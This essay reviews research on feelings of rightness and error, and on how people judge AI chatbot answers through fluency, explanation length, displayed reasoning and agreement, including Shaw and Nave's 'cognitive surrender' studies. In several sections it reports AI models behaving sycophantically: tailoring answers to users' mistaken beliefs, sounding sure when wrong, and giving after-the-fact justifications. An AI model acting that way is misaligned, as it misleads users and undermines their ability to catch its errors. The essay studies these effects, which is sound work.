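However, people might be less confident simply because their answer has less support. In a base-rate problem without a conflict, the numbers also support their answer. In the problem about Bill, the tempting answer includes a rock band, which does not suit him, while the tempting answer in the version without a conflict is just that he is an accountant. People could be less sure of an answer that fits the description less well without any sense of the rule they are breaking.

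### People who do not notice the conflict

Mata, Ferreira and Sherman, in *The Metacognitive Advantage of Deliberative Thinkers*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that people who rely on intuition alone have only one answer in mind and so have no conflict to notice. People who reason further usually think of the tempting answer first, so they end up knowing both answers and can be confident because they know which mistake they avoided.

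In one experiment, 75 students solved three problems of the bat-and-ball type and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 9. Average confidence was 7.30 among those who got all three wrong, compared with 8.70 among those who got all three right. Nearly two-thirds of those who got all three wrong said they would bet on their answers. All of them thought that most other people had given the same answers.

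In another experiment, which used a problem about a TV and a DVD, researchers asked people directly whether the other answer had occurred to them. Of those who settled on the correct answer, 72% had also thought of the tempting one, while only one person (4.2%) who settled on the tempting answer had thought of the correct one.

Mata and colleagues also showed the correct answers to seven people who had got all three problems wrong, describing the answers only as "possible solutions". Their average confidence fell from 7.43 to 3.71. They had the knowledge to recognize a better answer but apparently had not thought of it.

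Eight others who had got everything wrong saw the tempting answers, which matched their own, and their confidence rose from 6.63 to 8.50. These groups are tiny, and the rise was not statistically reliable when the researchers included people who had made other kinds of mistake. Still, it suggests that using an AI to check an answer could make a person surer of a mistake that they and the AI share.

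### How far the findings fit together

Much of the disagreement disappears once we recognize that people can be less confident in an answer and still be fairly sure of it. Mata (2023), in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, notes that people in conflict-detection studies have sometimes been 85% or even 91.5% confident in wrong answers. A person's confidence can be 85% instead of 95% without the correct answer, 5 cents, ever coming to mind. That person is sensitive to the conflict, as De Neys argues, but does not know the answer is wrong, as Mata argues.

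Researchers can tell that 85% confidence is unusually low because they have similar people's ratings on both versions of a problem. Someone who feels 85% sure while solving a single problem has nothing to compare that feeling with, and will probably go ahead with their answer.

Mata adds that people may notice something odd about a problem without sensing that their answer is wrong. The 2023 paper compared tricky problems with general-knowledge questions and, in two experiments, with ordinary problems that resembled them more closely. In those two experiments, people were less confident in wrong answers to the tricky problems than in correct answers to the ordinary ones. But their confidence in the wrong answers was still fairly high, averaging 6.27 out of 9 in one experiment.

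When Mata and colleagues used base-rate problems, people who always followed the description were almost as confident on conflict problems (6.54 out of 9) as on the others (6.73). This seems to contradict the 10-point drop, but the experiment could easily have missed a drop of that size because only 26 people fell into this group, and they rated their confidence once for each block of four problems.

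The high scores in the stamp-and-envelope studies are harder to explain. Students who gave a wrong answer rated their feeling of error, on average, at more than two-thirds of the maximum, yet people who made the same kind of mistake in Mata's experiments were confident enough to bet on their answers. The questionnaire probably explains some of this difference. The studies suggest that people who fall for a tricky problem are often slightly less sure than they would otherwise be, but that few clearly sense that they have made a mistake.

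### Is it just a weak feeling of rightness?

Newman and Thompson put feelings of rightness and error on one spectrum, but Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian (2014) list them separately in *Epistemic Feelings, Epistemic Emotions*. They define the feeling of rightness as the experience that a mental action succeeded, and the feeling of error as the experience that something went wrong during it. These definitions could describe either two distinct feelings or two ends of one scale.

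The calculation experiment gives some support for a single scale. People were less confident in the mistakes they failed to report, as one would expect if a feeling of error were simply confidence below some threshold.

Feelings of error seem to be more accurate than feelings of rightness. Thompson's studies found little relation between how right an answer felt and whether it was correct, while reports of error in mental calculation were quite accurate. Fernandez Cruz and colleagues suspect that the wording of the question is partly responsible. People who are asked how right they feel may look for signs that they are right and overlook their mistakes. Similarly, in memory research, people are less overconfident when they predict what they will forget instead of what they will remember.

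The tasks were also very different, so it is unclear how much the wording matters. A direct test would give everyone the same problems and, at the same point in each problem, ask half the people how right their answer feels and the other half how wrong it feels. If one set of ratings were roughly the reverse of the other and just as accurate, there would be little reason to treat the feeling of error as separate. If the ratings of wrongness identified more of the mistakes, the wording would matter in practice, whether or not there are two feelings.

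Timing might also distinguish feelings of error from feelings of rightness, since a feeling of error can arrive after the person has responded and kept checking. But a single feeling could change from rightness to error as the person gets new information. The evidence so far does not show whether there is one feeling or two.

### Does it make people rethink?

Gangemi and colleagues expected a strong feeling of error to make people think longer and change their answers, but neither their studies nor the calculation experiment could test this. People in the calculation experiment did slow down after making a mistake, but that doesn't show they were reconsidering their answers.

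Petrova found that stronger doubt went with more rethinking, which is the closest thing to a test. But this is a correlation, and doubting an answer may not be the same as sensing that it is wrong.

The experiment about the TV and the DVD shows that a second chance can achieve little. After people had answered, Mata and colleagues showed them the problem again with the crucial words underlined and let them change their answer. Ten people switched from the tempting answer to the correct one, but 23 gave the tempting answer again. The researchers did not ask whether those 23 had a feeling of error. If they did have one, it was not enough to correct them, even with a hint.

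### What a person has to know already

A wrong answer feels wrong only if it conflicts with something the person knows. De Neys and colleagues use this point to defend human reasoning. They argue that if students had no grasp of the principles behind the problems, nothing would conflict with their wrong answers and their confidence would not fall. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* similarly argues that educated adults who get the bat-and-ball problem wrong probably have some access to the correct answer, which takes only basic algebra.

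Comparing age groups may show what happens when people have less knowledge or are less able to use it. In a third experiment by De Neys and colleagues, confidence fell by 10 percentage points on conflict problems among 16-year-olds, but by only 4 points among 13-year-olds. The researchers attribute the smaller drop to the younger group's weaker ability to detect conflict. The 13-year-olds may also have known less about probability, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

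Almost all the evidence on the feeling of error therefore comes from problems that people could have solved themselves. But people often ask an AI about things they do not know. Suppose it writes that the Peace of Westphalia ended the Hundred Years' War in 1648. A reader who knows that it ended the Thirty Years' War will spot the mistake. Someone who remembers only that Joan of Arc fought in the Hundred Years' War, and that she lived long before 1648, may feel that something is off without knowing what. A reader who knows none of this has no reason to feel that anything is wrong.

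An answer that gives a reader no feeling of error is therefore more likely to be right if the reader knows the subject. Suppose an AI gets 20 questions out of 100 wrong, and a knowledgeable reader senses its errors as well as people sensed their own in mental calculation, which is a generous assumption because the reader is judging someone else's work. The reader would feel an error in about 13 of the 20 wrong answers and 4 of the 80 right ones. Of the 83 answers that felt fine, 7 would be wrong, or about 8%. All 100 answers might feel fine to a reader with no relevant knowledge, and 20% of them would be wrong.

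### Brain responses to an AI's answers

People's brains also respond to mistakes they see others make. Researchers have used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, to study people watching an automated system do a task with clear right answers. When the system made a mistake, the viewers' brain responses were similar to those that occur when people watch another person make one.

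Such responses are harder to interpret when people do not know the correct answer. In a more recent experiment, 34 people judged whether faces were real or AI-generated, then saw what they believed was an AI's independent judgment. The researchers had programmed these judgments to disagree with the participants a quarter of the time. Disagreement produced a distinctive pattern of brain activity, beginning about a fifth of a second after the supposed AI's answer appeared. The recordings do not show whether anyone had a feeling of error. The participants' own judgments were correct only about half the time, no better than guessing, so their brain responses to disagreement were not a sign that the AI was wrong.

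## Why an AI's answer can feel right when it is wrong

People who know little about a subject have few ways to sense an AI's mistakes, yet its answers can still feel right to them. One explanation has four steps:

1. How right an answer feels depends partly on how easily a person processes it.
2. When people work things out themselves, ease tells them something about difficulty, and they make fewer mistakes on easy problems.
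3. An AI writes equally readable text about easy and hard questions.
4. So the ease of reading an AI's answer says little about whether it is true.

Suppose a person answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Of the 65 answers that come easily, 60 are right (92%). Of the other 35, only 20 are right (57%), so those 35 are the ones to recheck. Suppose an AI also gets 80 out of 100 right, but all its answers are easy to read. Ease no longer helps the reader choose which answers to recheck, and a reader who still assumes that easy answers are right 92% of the time will be overconfident by 12 percentage points.

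The argument also applies to a reliable AI. If it got 98 of 100 answers right, the same reader would be slightly underconfident but would still have no idea which two were wrong. The reader mainly loses resolution, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a more accurate AI does not restore it.

The first step in this explanation has the weakest support, because someone reading a chatbot's reply may have no first answer of their own to feel right about. Hard-to-read fonts also left feelings of rightness unchanged, so clear prose alone may do little to make an answer feel right. Topolinski and Reber's experiment on the timing of supplied solutions gives better support, but judging those solutions is very different from reading a page of AI text.

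### What the feeling evaluates

In *How does metacognition work?* (2016), the philosopher Joëlle Proust considers someone who feels that she knows a name but cannot yet retrieve it. Her feeling can't come from inspecting the name, because she hasn't found it. People can also feel strongly that they know something when the fragments they have remembered are wrong. Proust explains the feeling as the brain's prediction of success, based on signs of how the search is going, such as how quickly neural activity starts and how coherent it is. The feeling is therefore an evaluation of the mental process, and only indirectly of the content.

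Proust thinks feelings of rightness and error are generally reliable, because the brain adjusts its predictions according to how earlier ones turned out. But these feelings become a source of illusion when people rely on them for more than the feelings can predict.

Proust's account, though not about AI, suggests why AI answers are hard to judge by feel. A person who does a sum monitors the process that produces the answer, but if an AI does it, the person monitors only their own reading, which can go smoothly even when the sum is wrong. The brain's adjustments will not help much either if the reader rarely finds out which answers were wrong.

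### Speed and polish

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, note that people use how long someone takes to respond to decide how confident to be in that person. This makes sense with a colleague, who can probably answer a tax question at once only if it has come up before. But a chatbot can start writing immediately even when its answer will be wrong. Some models spend longer on harder problems, but the delay also depends on settings and on how busy the servers are.

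Fluent wording can also make an answer feel right. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, points out that people usually need organized knowledge to speak fluently about a complicated subject, and that they hesitate when they are unsure. A language model's false statements, however, are as grammatical as its true ones.

Maynard cites experiments in which fluent statements seemed truer, even to people who knew better or had been warned. The experiments did not use AI answers, so although they make it plausible that fluency affects how true an AI's answer seems, they don't show how large the effect is.

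### Longer explanations

The evidence about length is more direct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 301 people 40 questions each, along with an AI's answer to each question and an explanation. Some got trivia questions, and others got multiple-choice questions of high-school to professional difficulty. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct, so the experiments measured confidence, not the feeling of rightness.

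The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, confidence was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and took the probability it assigned to "true".

The table shows resolution with the models' ordinary explanations, as the chance that a random right answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one (50% is no better than guessing):

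| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 59% |

The models are old, but the comparison is useful. Each model contained information about which answers were doubtful, but its explanations conveyed very little of it to the reader.

People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain part of this. To get a wide range of model confidence, the researchers used a set on which the two models got only about half the answers right, so readers who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have been too confident. But that would not explain why people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

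In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations typically had between 64 and 115 words, and short ones between 24 and 34. Replies with no explanation gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", in about nine words. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. Yet their resolution was no better with long explanations (54%) than with none (57%).

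The researchers set the length of the explanations, so this is causal evidence. Longer explanations also contain more reasons, so people may have responded to the reasons rather than the length. Either way, the extra text made people surer without helping them spot the wrong answers.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound so sure. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer detailed explanations. A model that has already produced an answer may also generate whatever text best fits it. In the multiple-choice experiments, the model explained its answer after choosing it, so the explanation was a justification, not a record of how the model reached the answer.

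### Displayed reasoning

Many AI systems now display their reasoning or a summary of it. To test whether this helps, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people a chatbot to consult on ten problems in the style of the US law school admission test. The researchers chose the problems so that the chatbots got five of the ten right. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning before they could reveal the answer.

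| | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (out of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Confidence in their own answers (0 to 100) | 80.7 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries of the AI's reasoning raised trust in it by about 0.2 points without improving scores. Both groups used the same model, GPT-5, so the AI was no more accurate for the people who saw summaries. Their confidence in their own answers was not reliably higher either. The summaries apparently made the AI seem more trustworthy in general, which is different from making a particular answer feel right.

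The group that saw the full reasoning did worst, but it is hard to know why. GPT-5's full reasoning is not available, so this group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b. They also had to press a button to see the final answer. Either difference could have affected their scores.

People who found the chatbot more interesting and exciting overestimated their scores more, even after the researchers took trust into account. Fernandes and colleagues think a smooth, pleasant exchange makes people believe they have done well. However, people rated the chatbot after estimating their scores, so believing they had done well may have made them enjoy it more.

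The reasoning steps a model displays also may not match the computation that produced its answer. A reader can find every step convincing and still not know how the model reached its conclusion.

### Agreement and flattery

People also judge advisers by whether the advice matches their own opinion. This can be sensible when they have no way to check the advice. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) proposes that people use their own confidence in place of feedback. Suppose someone is 80% sure of the answer to a question with two options, and an adviser picks the other one. By their own estimate, the adviser has only a 20% chance of being right, so they should trust the adviser a bit less in future. If they had been only 55% sure, the disagreement would have been much weaker evidence about the adviser.

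Agreement is a sign of an adviser's accuracy when the two people make independent mistakes. On questions with two possible answers, someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an adviser who is right 80% of the time on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of questions, and with an adviser who is right 60% of the time on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%.

The feeling of rightness is an unreliable guide when the adviser shares the person's mistakes. In one experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots, heard the opinion of a virtual adviser with a human face and voice, and then answered again. The researchers controlled how often each of four advisers was right and how often each agreed with the participant. The table compares two of these advisers over ten judgments, of which the participant typically got seven right.

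| | Accurate adviser who often disagrees | Inaccurate adviser who usually agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the participant is right | 5.5 times out of 7 | 5.5 times out of 7 |
| Agrees when the participant is wrong | 0.5 times out of 3 | 2.5 times out of 3 |
| Overall agreement | 60% | 80% |
| Adviser's accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Chance that the participant is right when the two agree | 92% | 69% |

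Participants had a 70% chance of being right before they heard any advice. Agreement from the inaccurate adviser should therefore have made them very slightly less confident.

Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. Among the others, trust ratings depended on how often an adviser agreed with them, with no detectable effect of accuracy. Accurate advisers still had somewhat more influence on these participants' answers, so they seem to have noticed some difference that their ratings didn't reflect. Even participants who heard the tone gave equally accurate advisers higher ratings if they agreed more often.

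Another experiment used three advisers who were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often. One of them agreed more when the participant was already confident, as someone with the same biases might. Participants trusted this adviser most when they got no feedback and least when they did, but in each case only one of the two comparisons with the other advisers showed a reliable difference.

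These people counted dots with human-looking advisers, so applying the results to chatbots requires a further inference. But a chatbot can easily share a reader's mistakes. Both may have picked up the same misconception from similar books and websites. The model may also adapt its answer to what the reader seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. Someone who asks, "My lease lets me leave with a month's notice, doesn't it?" has already shown which answer they want. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review of how people use language models, argues that such leading questions are common.

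Maynard cites a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that models trained on human feedback tend to give answers that match users' beliefs, even mistaken ones. This may be partly because the people who rated answers sometimes preferred well-written flattery to a correct answer.

If a model always agreed with the reader, its agreement would carry no information. A reader who was 70% sure before asking should still be 70% sure afterward. But if they mistook the model for an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time, they would become about 90% sure, since (0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.90.

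### Does AI text get past people's vigilance?

Maynard combines several of these cues into a broader argument that people may accept AI text by default because it gives them few reasons to doubt it. The argument builds on Dan Sperber and colleagues' theory of epistemic vigilance, which holds that people constantly monitor what others tell them for such reasons. Hesitation can be a reason for doubt, and so can an obvious motive, as when a salesperson recommends the more expensive model.

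Chatbots reassure people because they write fluently, are helpful and earn no commission. These features, which Maynard calls "honest non-signals", are real, but they don't show that an answer is correct. A person who writes fluently about tax law has probably studied it, while a language model can write just as fluently about a law that does not exist.

Maynard describes four ways in which this could weaken vigilance, and says that direct tests of the hypothesis have yet to be done. The evidence for each is quite different:

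- **Fluency without understanding** has experimental support, but mostly from statements that no AI wrote.
- **Sycophancy** has the most direct support, since researchers have observed it in language models. Whether people notice it less in an AI than in a person is a separate question.
- **Warmth and apparent competence with nothing at stake** is largely an analogy with how people judge one another.
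- **Letting the AI do the evaluating**, for example by asking it whether an argument is any good, rests on weaker evidence. In a study of 666 people, those who used AI more were less disposed to think critically, but Maynard acknowledges that such people may simply be drawn to AI.

Maynard also compares vigilance to an immune system that fails to recognize a new pathogen, which illustrates the hypothesis but is not evidence for it. The paper's most striking evidence is a study of nearly 77,000 people in which AI-written messages changed attitudes more than human-written ones. However, the study measured short-term persuasion, and people can be persuaded while remaining vigilant. Maynard suggests that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

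Some findings count against a strong version of the claim. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers were much less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure", so they were paying attention to signs of doubt. In the experiment on displayed reasoning, 21% of the people who saw full reasoning and 29% of those who saw summaries said they formed their own answer and compared it with the AI's.

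A simpler explanation is that many readers remain vigilant, but most of the signs they look for do not distinguish an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. To test whether AI text lowers vigilance, researchers could give readers equally fluent passages containing the same mistakes, telling half the readers that an AI wrote the passages and the other half that a person did. Maynard's hypothesis would have much better support if readers caught fewer mistakes when they believed an AI wrote the passages.

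### Explanations that expose mistakes

Clear explanations can also help readers find errors. Suppose someone asks an AI what day of the week March 12 is. If the AI answers "Friday" without explanation, the reader has to accept that or look it up. If it explains that March 3 is a Tuesday and that March 12 is ten days later, the reader may notice that the gap is actually nine days, so March 12 is a Thursday.

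Good writing makes such mistakes easier to find. A reader who gets stuck in muddled prose can't tell whether the problem is the wording or the reasoning, but if the prose is clear, the problem is more likely the reasoning. Proust's account suggests that clear writing also helps because readers who work through the steps do part of the thinking themselves, so their feelings can reflect how that thinking went.

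This reply is good in principle, but the experiments offer limited support for it. Steyvers and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to people who mostly lacked the knowledge to check the AI's explanations. When these people overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions.

The law-school problems are a fairer test, because they depend more on logic than on specialist knowledge. All three groups scored higher than the chatbots' five out of ten, so people must have corrected some of the AI's mistakes. But people who saw a summary of the reasoning did no better than those who saw only the answer.

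One participant described checking the AI's reasoning whenever its answer differed from their own, and keeping their own answer if the reasoning was not persuasive. Explanations could well help people who use them this way. But the group averages also include people who mainly took their answers from the AI, who made up 35% of those who saw the full reasoning and 28% of those who saw summaries.

### When the model states its uncertainty

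Another remedy is to tell readers how likely the model is to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues had models write explanations worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer, regardless of the model's actual confidence. Readers were more confident in the answer when the wording was more certain.

The researchers then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, readers judged the AI's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation based on selected trials, so it does not show how people would respond over time to an AI whose wording always matched its confidence.

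Suppose an AI gets 80 out of 100 answers right and expresses doubt about 20 answers, 12 of which are wrong. A reader who checks only those 20 will find 12 of the 20 mistakes, and 90% of the 80 unchecked answers will be right. If the AI expressed doubt at random, the reader would find only about four mistakes by checking 20 answers.

An AI's stated doubt helps readers only if it matches the real chance of error. In the experiment, "I am sure" raised readers' confidence even when the model's confidence was low. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that high confidence ratings from an AI can increase trust even when the AI is inaccurate.

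Steyvers and Peters report that language models seldom express uncertainty, possibly because the people whose preferences shape their training dislike hesitant answers. They also report that a model's stated confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones less well than its internal probabilities do. A more recent review, *Metacognition in LLMs* by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), finds that study results still conflict on how well models can judge their own answers.

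Even accurate statements of uncertainty have a limited effect on their own. When the wording matched the model's confidence, people were better at recognizing doubtful answers, but they still didn't know the right ones, so their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve.

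## What people do with wrong AI answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on what people do when a chatbot gives them a wrong answer. The 1,372 participants, including those in a small online repeat of the first experiment, tried seven trick problems like the bat-and-ball problem.

Most participants could consult a chatbot beside the problem as much as they liked, or ignore it. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, with hidden instructions to give the correct answer on about half the problems, picked at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the rest. It added a short explanation in both cases. Participants typed in whatever answer they preferred.

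The first experiment took place in a university laboratory, where 121 people had no chatbot and 238 had one.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Problems on which people opened the chatbot | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer after opening it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

People rejected wrong answers more often than right ones (20.2% against 7.3%), so they could tell the two apart to some extent. They followed the right answers even though these were less tempting than the wrong ones. Reading a correct explanation probably helped, since people who get such problems wrong can often recognize the correct answer.

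### How often people followed a wrong answer

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, an article on a newer study of how AI affects people's willingness to say "I don't know", summarizes this result as people accepting incorrect AI answers 80% of the time. But that figure covers only the problems on which people opened the chatbot. They opened it on 52.8% of the problems where it was wrong and accepted its answer on 79.8% of those, which is about 42% of all the problems where it was wrong. On most of the rest, they never saw the wrong answer.

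The figures also show how well people did when they didn't open the chatbot. They solved 31.5 of every 100 problems on which it was wrong. At most 10.7 of these came from the 52.8 problems on which they opened it, because they rejected its answer only about a fifth of the time. The other 20.8 or more came from the 47.2 problems on which they didn't open it, a success rate of at least 44%. The same calculation for problems on which the chatbot was right gives about 45%. Both rates are close to the 45.8% that people without a chatbot achieved, so the chatbot's effect seems to come almost entirely from the problems on which people opened it.

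Many people who followed a wrong answer would have been wrong anyway. Out of every 100 problems on which people opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it on about 80 and solved at most 20. Without it, they would probably have solved about 46. So the chatbot caused roughly 26 mistakes, about a third of the 80. In the other cases, it mostly repeated or replaced a mistake the person would have made alone.

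The chatbot group still did better on average, solving about 51% of the problems, although the chatbot was wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way however reliable the chatbot was, and it was right on a fraction q of the problems, they would solve 31.5 + 39.5q percent. That is more than the 45.8% solved without the chatbot whenever q is above about 0.36. People would probably consult a very unreliable chatbot less, but the calculation shows that following wrong answers can be a side effect of a habit that helps overall.

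### What "cognitive surrender" means

Shaw and Nave call this behavior cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They treat AI as a "System 3" alongside intuition and deliberation, and argue that it can replace both. They contrast surrender with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a particular task but keeps thinking, as when using a calculator. They think surrender can be rational, since deferring to a system that performs better is sometimes the best choice.

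To measure surrender, Shaw and Nave took the problems from all three experiments on which people had opened the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. People followed the wrong answer on 73.2% of these problems, which counted as surrender. On 19.7%, they rejected it and solved the problem, which counted as offloading. On the remaining 7.1%, they rejected it but still got the problem wrong.

This measure records what people answered, not how much they thought about it. Someone who spent two minutes checking the chatbot's explanation and missed the flaw would count as having surrendered, as would someone who had already settled on 10 cents and opened the chatbot to confirm it. Surrender is one plausible reason for following a wrong answer, but the 73.2% figure includes people who had other reasons.

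Some people were more likely than others to follow wrong answers. Across the three experiments, the chatbot's accuracy made more difference to people who trusted AI more, and less to people who scored higher on a short intelligence test or said they enjoyed effortful thinking. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that people who are able and willing to work out a problem are better protected against wrong answers.

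### Confidence with and without a chatbot

At the end of the first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their overall confidence at 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those without it. Accuracy rose by only 5 or 6 points, so only part of this 11.7-point increase was justified. If we read the ratings as estimates of the share of problems solved, people without the chatbot were overconfident by about 19 or 20 points (65.3% against an actual 45.8%), and people with it by about 26 (77.0% against 51%).

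People who by chance got more problems on which the chatbot was wrong were not reliably less confident than the others. But a single confidence rating at the end cannot show whether people doubted particular answers, so in the third experiment Shaw and Nave asked for a rating after each answer.

People's confidence averaged 82.2% on problems with the chatbot and 77.5% on a problem without it. It was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Still, each extra 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of a correct answer.

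These two results may look contradictory, but they come from different comparisons. The first compares average confidence on two sets of problems, and the second compares correct and incorrect answers within each set. Here is an invented example with 100 problems of each kind:

| Chatbot's answer | Person's answer | Number | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | 75 | 84% |
| Right | Wrong | 25 | 76% |
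| Wrong | Correct | 40 | 88% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 60 | 78% |

Average confidence is 82% in both sets, so you can't tell from it that the chatbot was wrong in the second. But in each set, people are more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. People who solve a problem despite the chatbot's wrong answer might be especially sure, because they know which mistake they avoided.

In the real data, confidence only weakly predicted whether an answer was correct. If an answer given with 70% confidence has an even chance of being correct, 22% higher odds means that an answer given with 80% confidence has about a 55% chance. Rechecking the least confident answers first would make sense, but many mistakes would remain among the confident ones.

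PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* describes a study in which people were less confident in their own decisions when they believed their partner was a machine, although they performed just as well. The researchers had told participants that the machine was no better than a human, but suspect that participants assumed it was better. This does not necessarily conflict with Shaw and Nave's results, because a person can feel less sure of their own judgment when working with a machine and more sure of an answer they took from one.

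### Deadlines, rewards and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on every problem except one, chosen at random. About half had 30 seconds per problem, and the rest had no time limit. The third experiment, with 450 people, was similar but had no time limit for anyone. About half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was correct.

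| | No deadline | 30 seconds | No rewards or feedback | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Followed right answers after opening it | 80.3% | 67.4% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong answers after opening it | 74.6% | 72.3% | 80.0% | 57.7% |

The deadline made people worse at the problems but did not make them follow wrong answers more often. They followed fewer right ones, perhaps because some ran out of time. In the pooled analysis, surrender was more common relative to correct rejections under a deadline, probably because people who rejected a wrong answer had little time to find the right one. They found it on only 6.2% of these problems, about 12 percentage points less than without a deadline.

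Under the deadline, people who opened the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of problems when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. People who opened it at most once solved 34.0%. Participants chose how much to use it, so these groups may have differed in other ways.

Rewards and feedback had a larger effect on what people accepted. People who received them rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, so they had become better at telling right from wrong answers, not just more suspicious.

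The group given rewards and feedback also solved many more problems without the chatbot, and a wrong chatbot still lowered their performance considerably. They solved 45.5% of problems when the chatbot was wrong, 19 percentage points less than without it. In the group without rewards, the drop was 12 points, from 42.4% to 30.7%. The difference between these drops is imprecise because each person had only one problem without the chatbot. Still, the results suggest that rewards and feedback mainly improved performance in general, without making a wrong chatbot less harmful.

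The experiment also can't separate the effects of the rewards and the feedback. The money may have made people willing to think harder. The feedback could have taught them that the chatbot made mistakes, or that an obvious answer to this kind of problem is usually wrong. Someone who learned either lesson could reject more wrong answers without a clearer sense of which answers were wrong.

### Overestimating one's own score

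Each trick problem had one tempting wrong answer, which the chatbot gave whenever it was wrong. Law-school reasoning problems are more varied. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) tested how well people who used ChatGPT on such problems could estimate their own scores. They gave people 20 problems and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. Some of these researchers later ran the experiment on displayed reasoning.

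In the first experiment, 246 people used ChatGPT, and the researchers compared them with 3,543 people who had done the same problems without AI in an earlier study. A second experiment, with 452 people, had its own group without AI. This time the researchers also promised a bonus for accurately estimating how one had done, in case people in the first experiment had not tried hard to do so.

| | First experiment, with ChatGPT | Second experiment, with ChatGPT | Second experiment, without AI |
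|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (out of 20) | 12.98 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 16.50 | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores; the 3,543 people without AI solved 9.45 problems on average. But ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, slightly more than the people who used it. So on average its users did not improve on its answers, though they thought they had solved about 17 problems.

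The second experiment does not clearly support the headline of Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. Access to ChatGPT raised both actual and estimated scores by about 3.5 points, so people overestimated their scores by about as much with it as without it.

Nobody could estimate a score above 20, so a person who solved 13 problems could overestimate by at most 7, while a person who solved 10 could overestimate by 10. This limit may have hidden some extra overconfidence in the ChatGPT group. In the first experiment, a statistical model that allowed for the limit did find more overestimation with ChatGPT than in the earlier sample, but that comparison is between people from different studies.

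Users in the first experiment also overestimated ChatGPT. Afterward, they guessed that it would have solved 17.7 problems on its own, about four too many, and that they would have solved 11.6 without it. Someone who takes most of their answers from a system they think gets almost 18 right will naturally guess that they got about 17. Users could therefore have overestimated their own scores because of a general belief about ChatGPT, even if its individual answers didn't feel especially right.

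In the first experiment, 59% of people described relying heavily on the AI, for example by pasting in the question and accepting the reply. Aalto University reports that most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question. But the 11,944 prompts in the first experiment average about 2.4 per problem, so some people must have sent many more.

People's average confidence was slightly higher for correct answers (82.5 out of 100) than for wrong ones (77.0). There was about a 62% chance that a person gave a higher rating to a given correct answer than to a given wrong one. This is close to the 59% or 60% for people who judged AI explanations in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

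### Does knowing about AI help?

In the first experiment, participants who rated their technical understanding of AI higher overestimated their scores more. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, puts this strongly in the press release: "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence."

Technical understanding had a correlation of only 0.21 with overestimation, accounting for about 4% of the variation in how much people overestimated. Scores on two other parts of the questionnaire, on judging AI critically and on using it in practice, were not reliably related to it. People who scored higher on them were more confident on average, but no part of the questionnaire predicted how well people's confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

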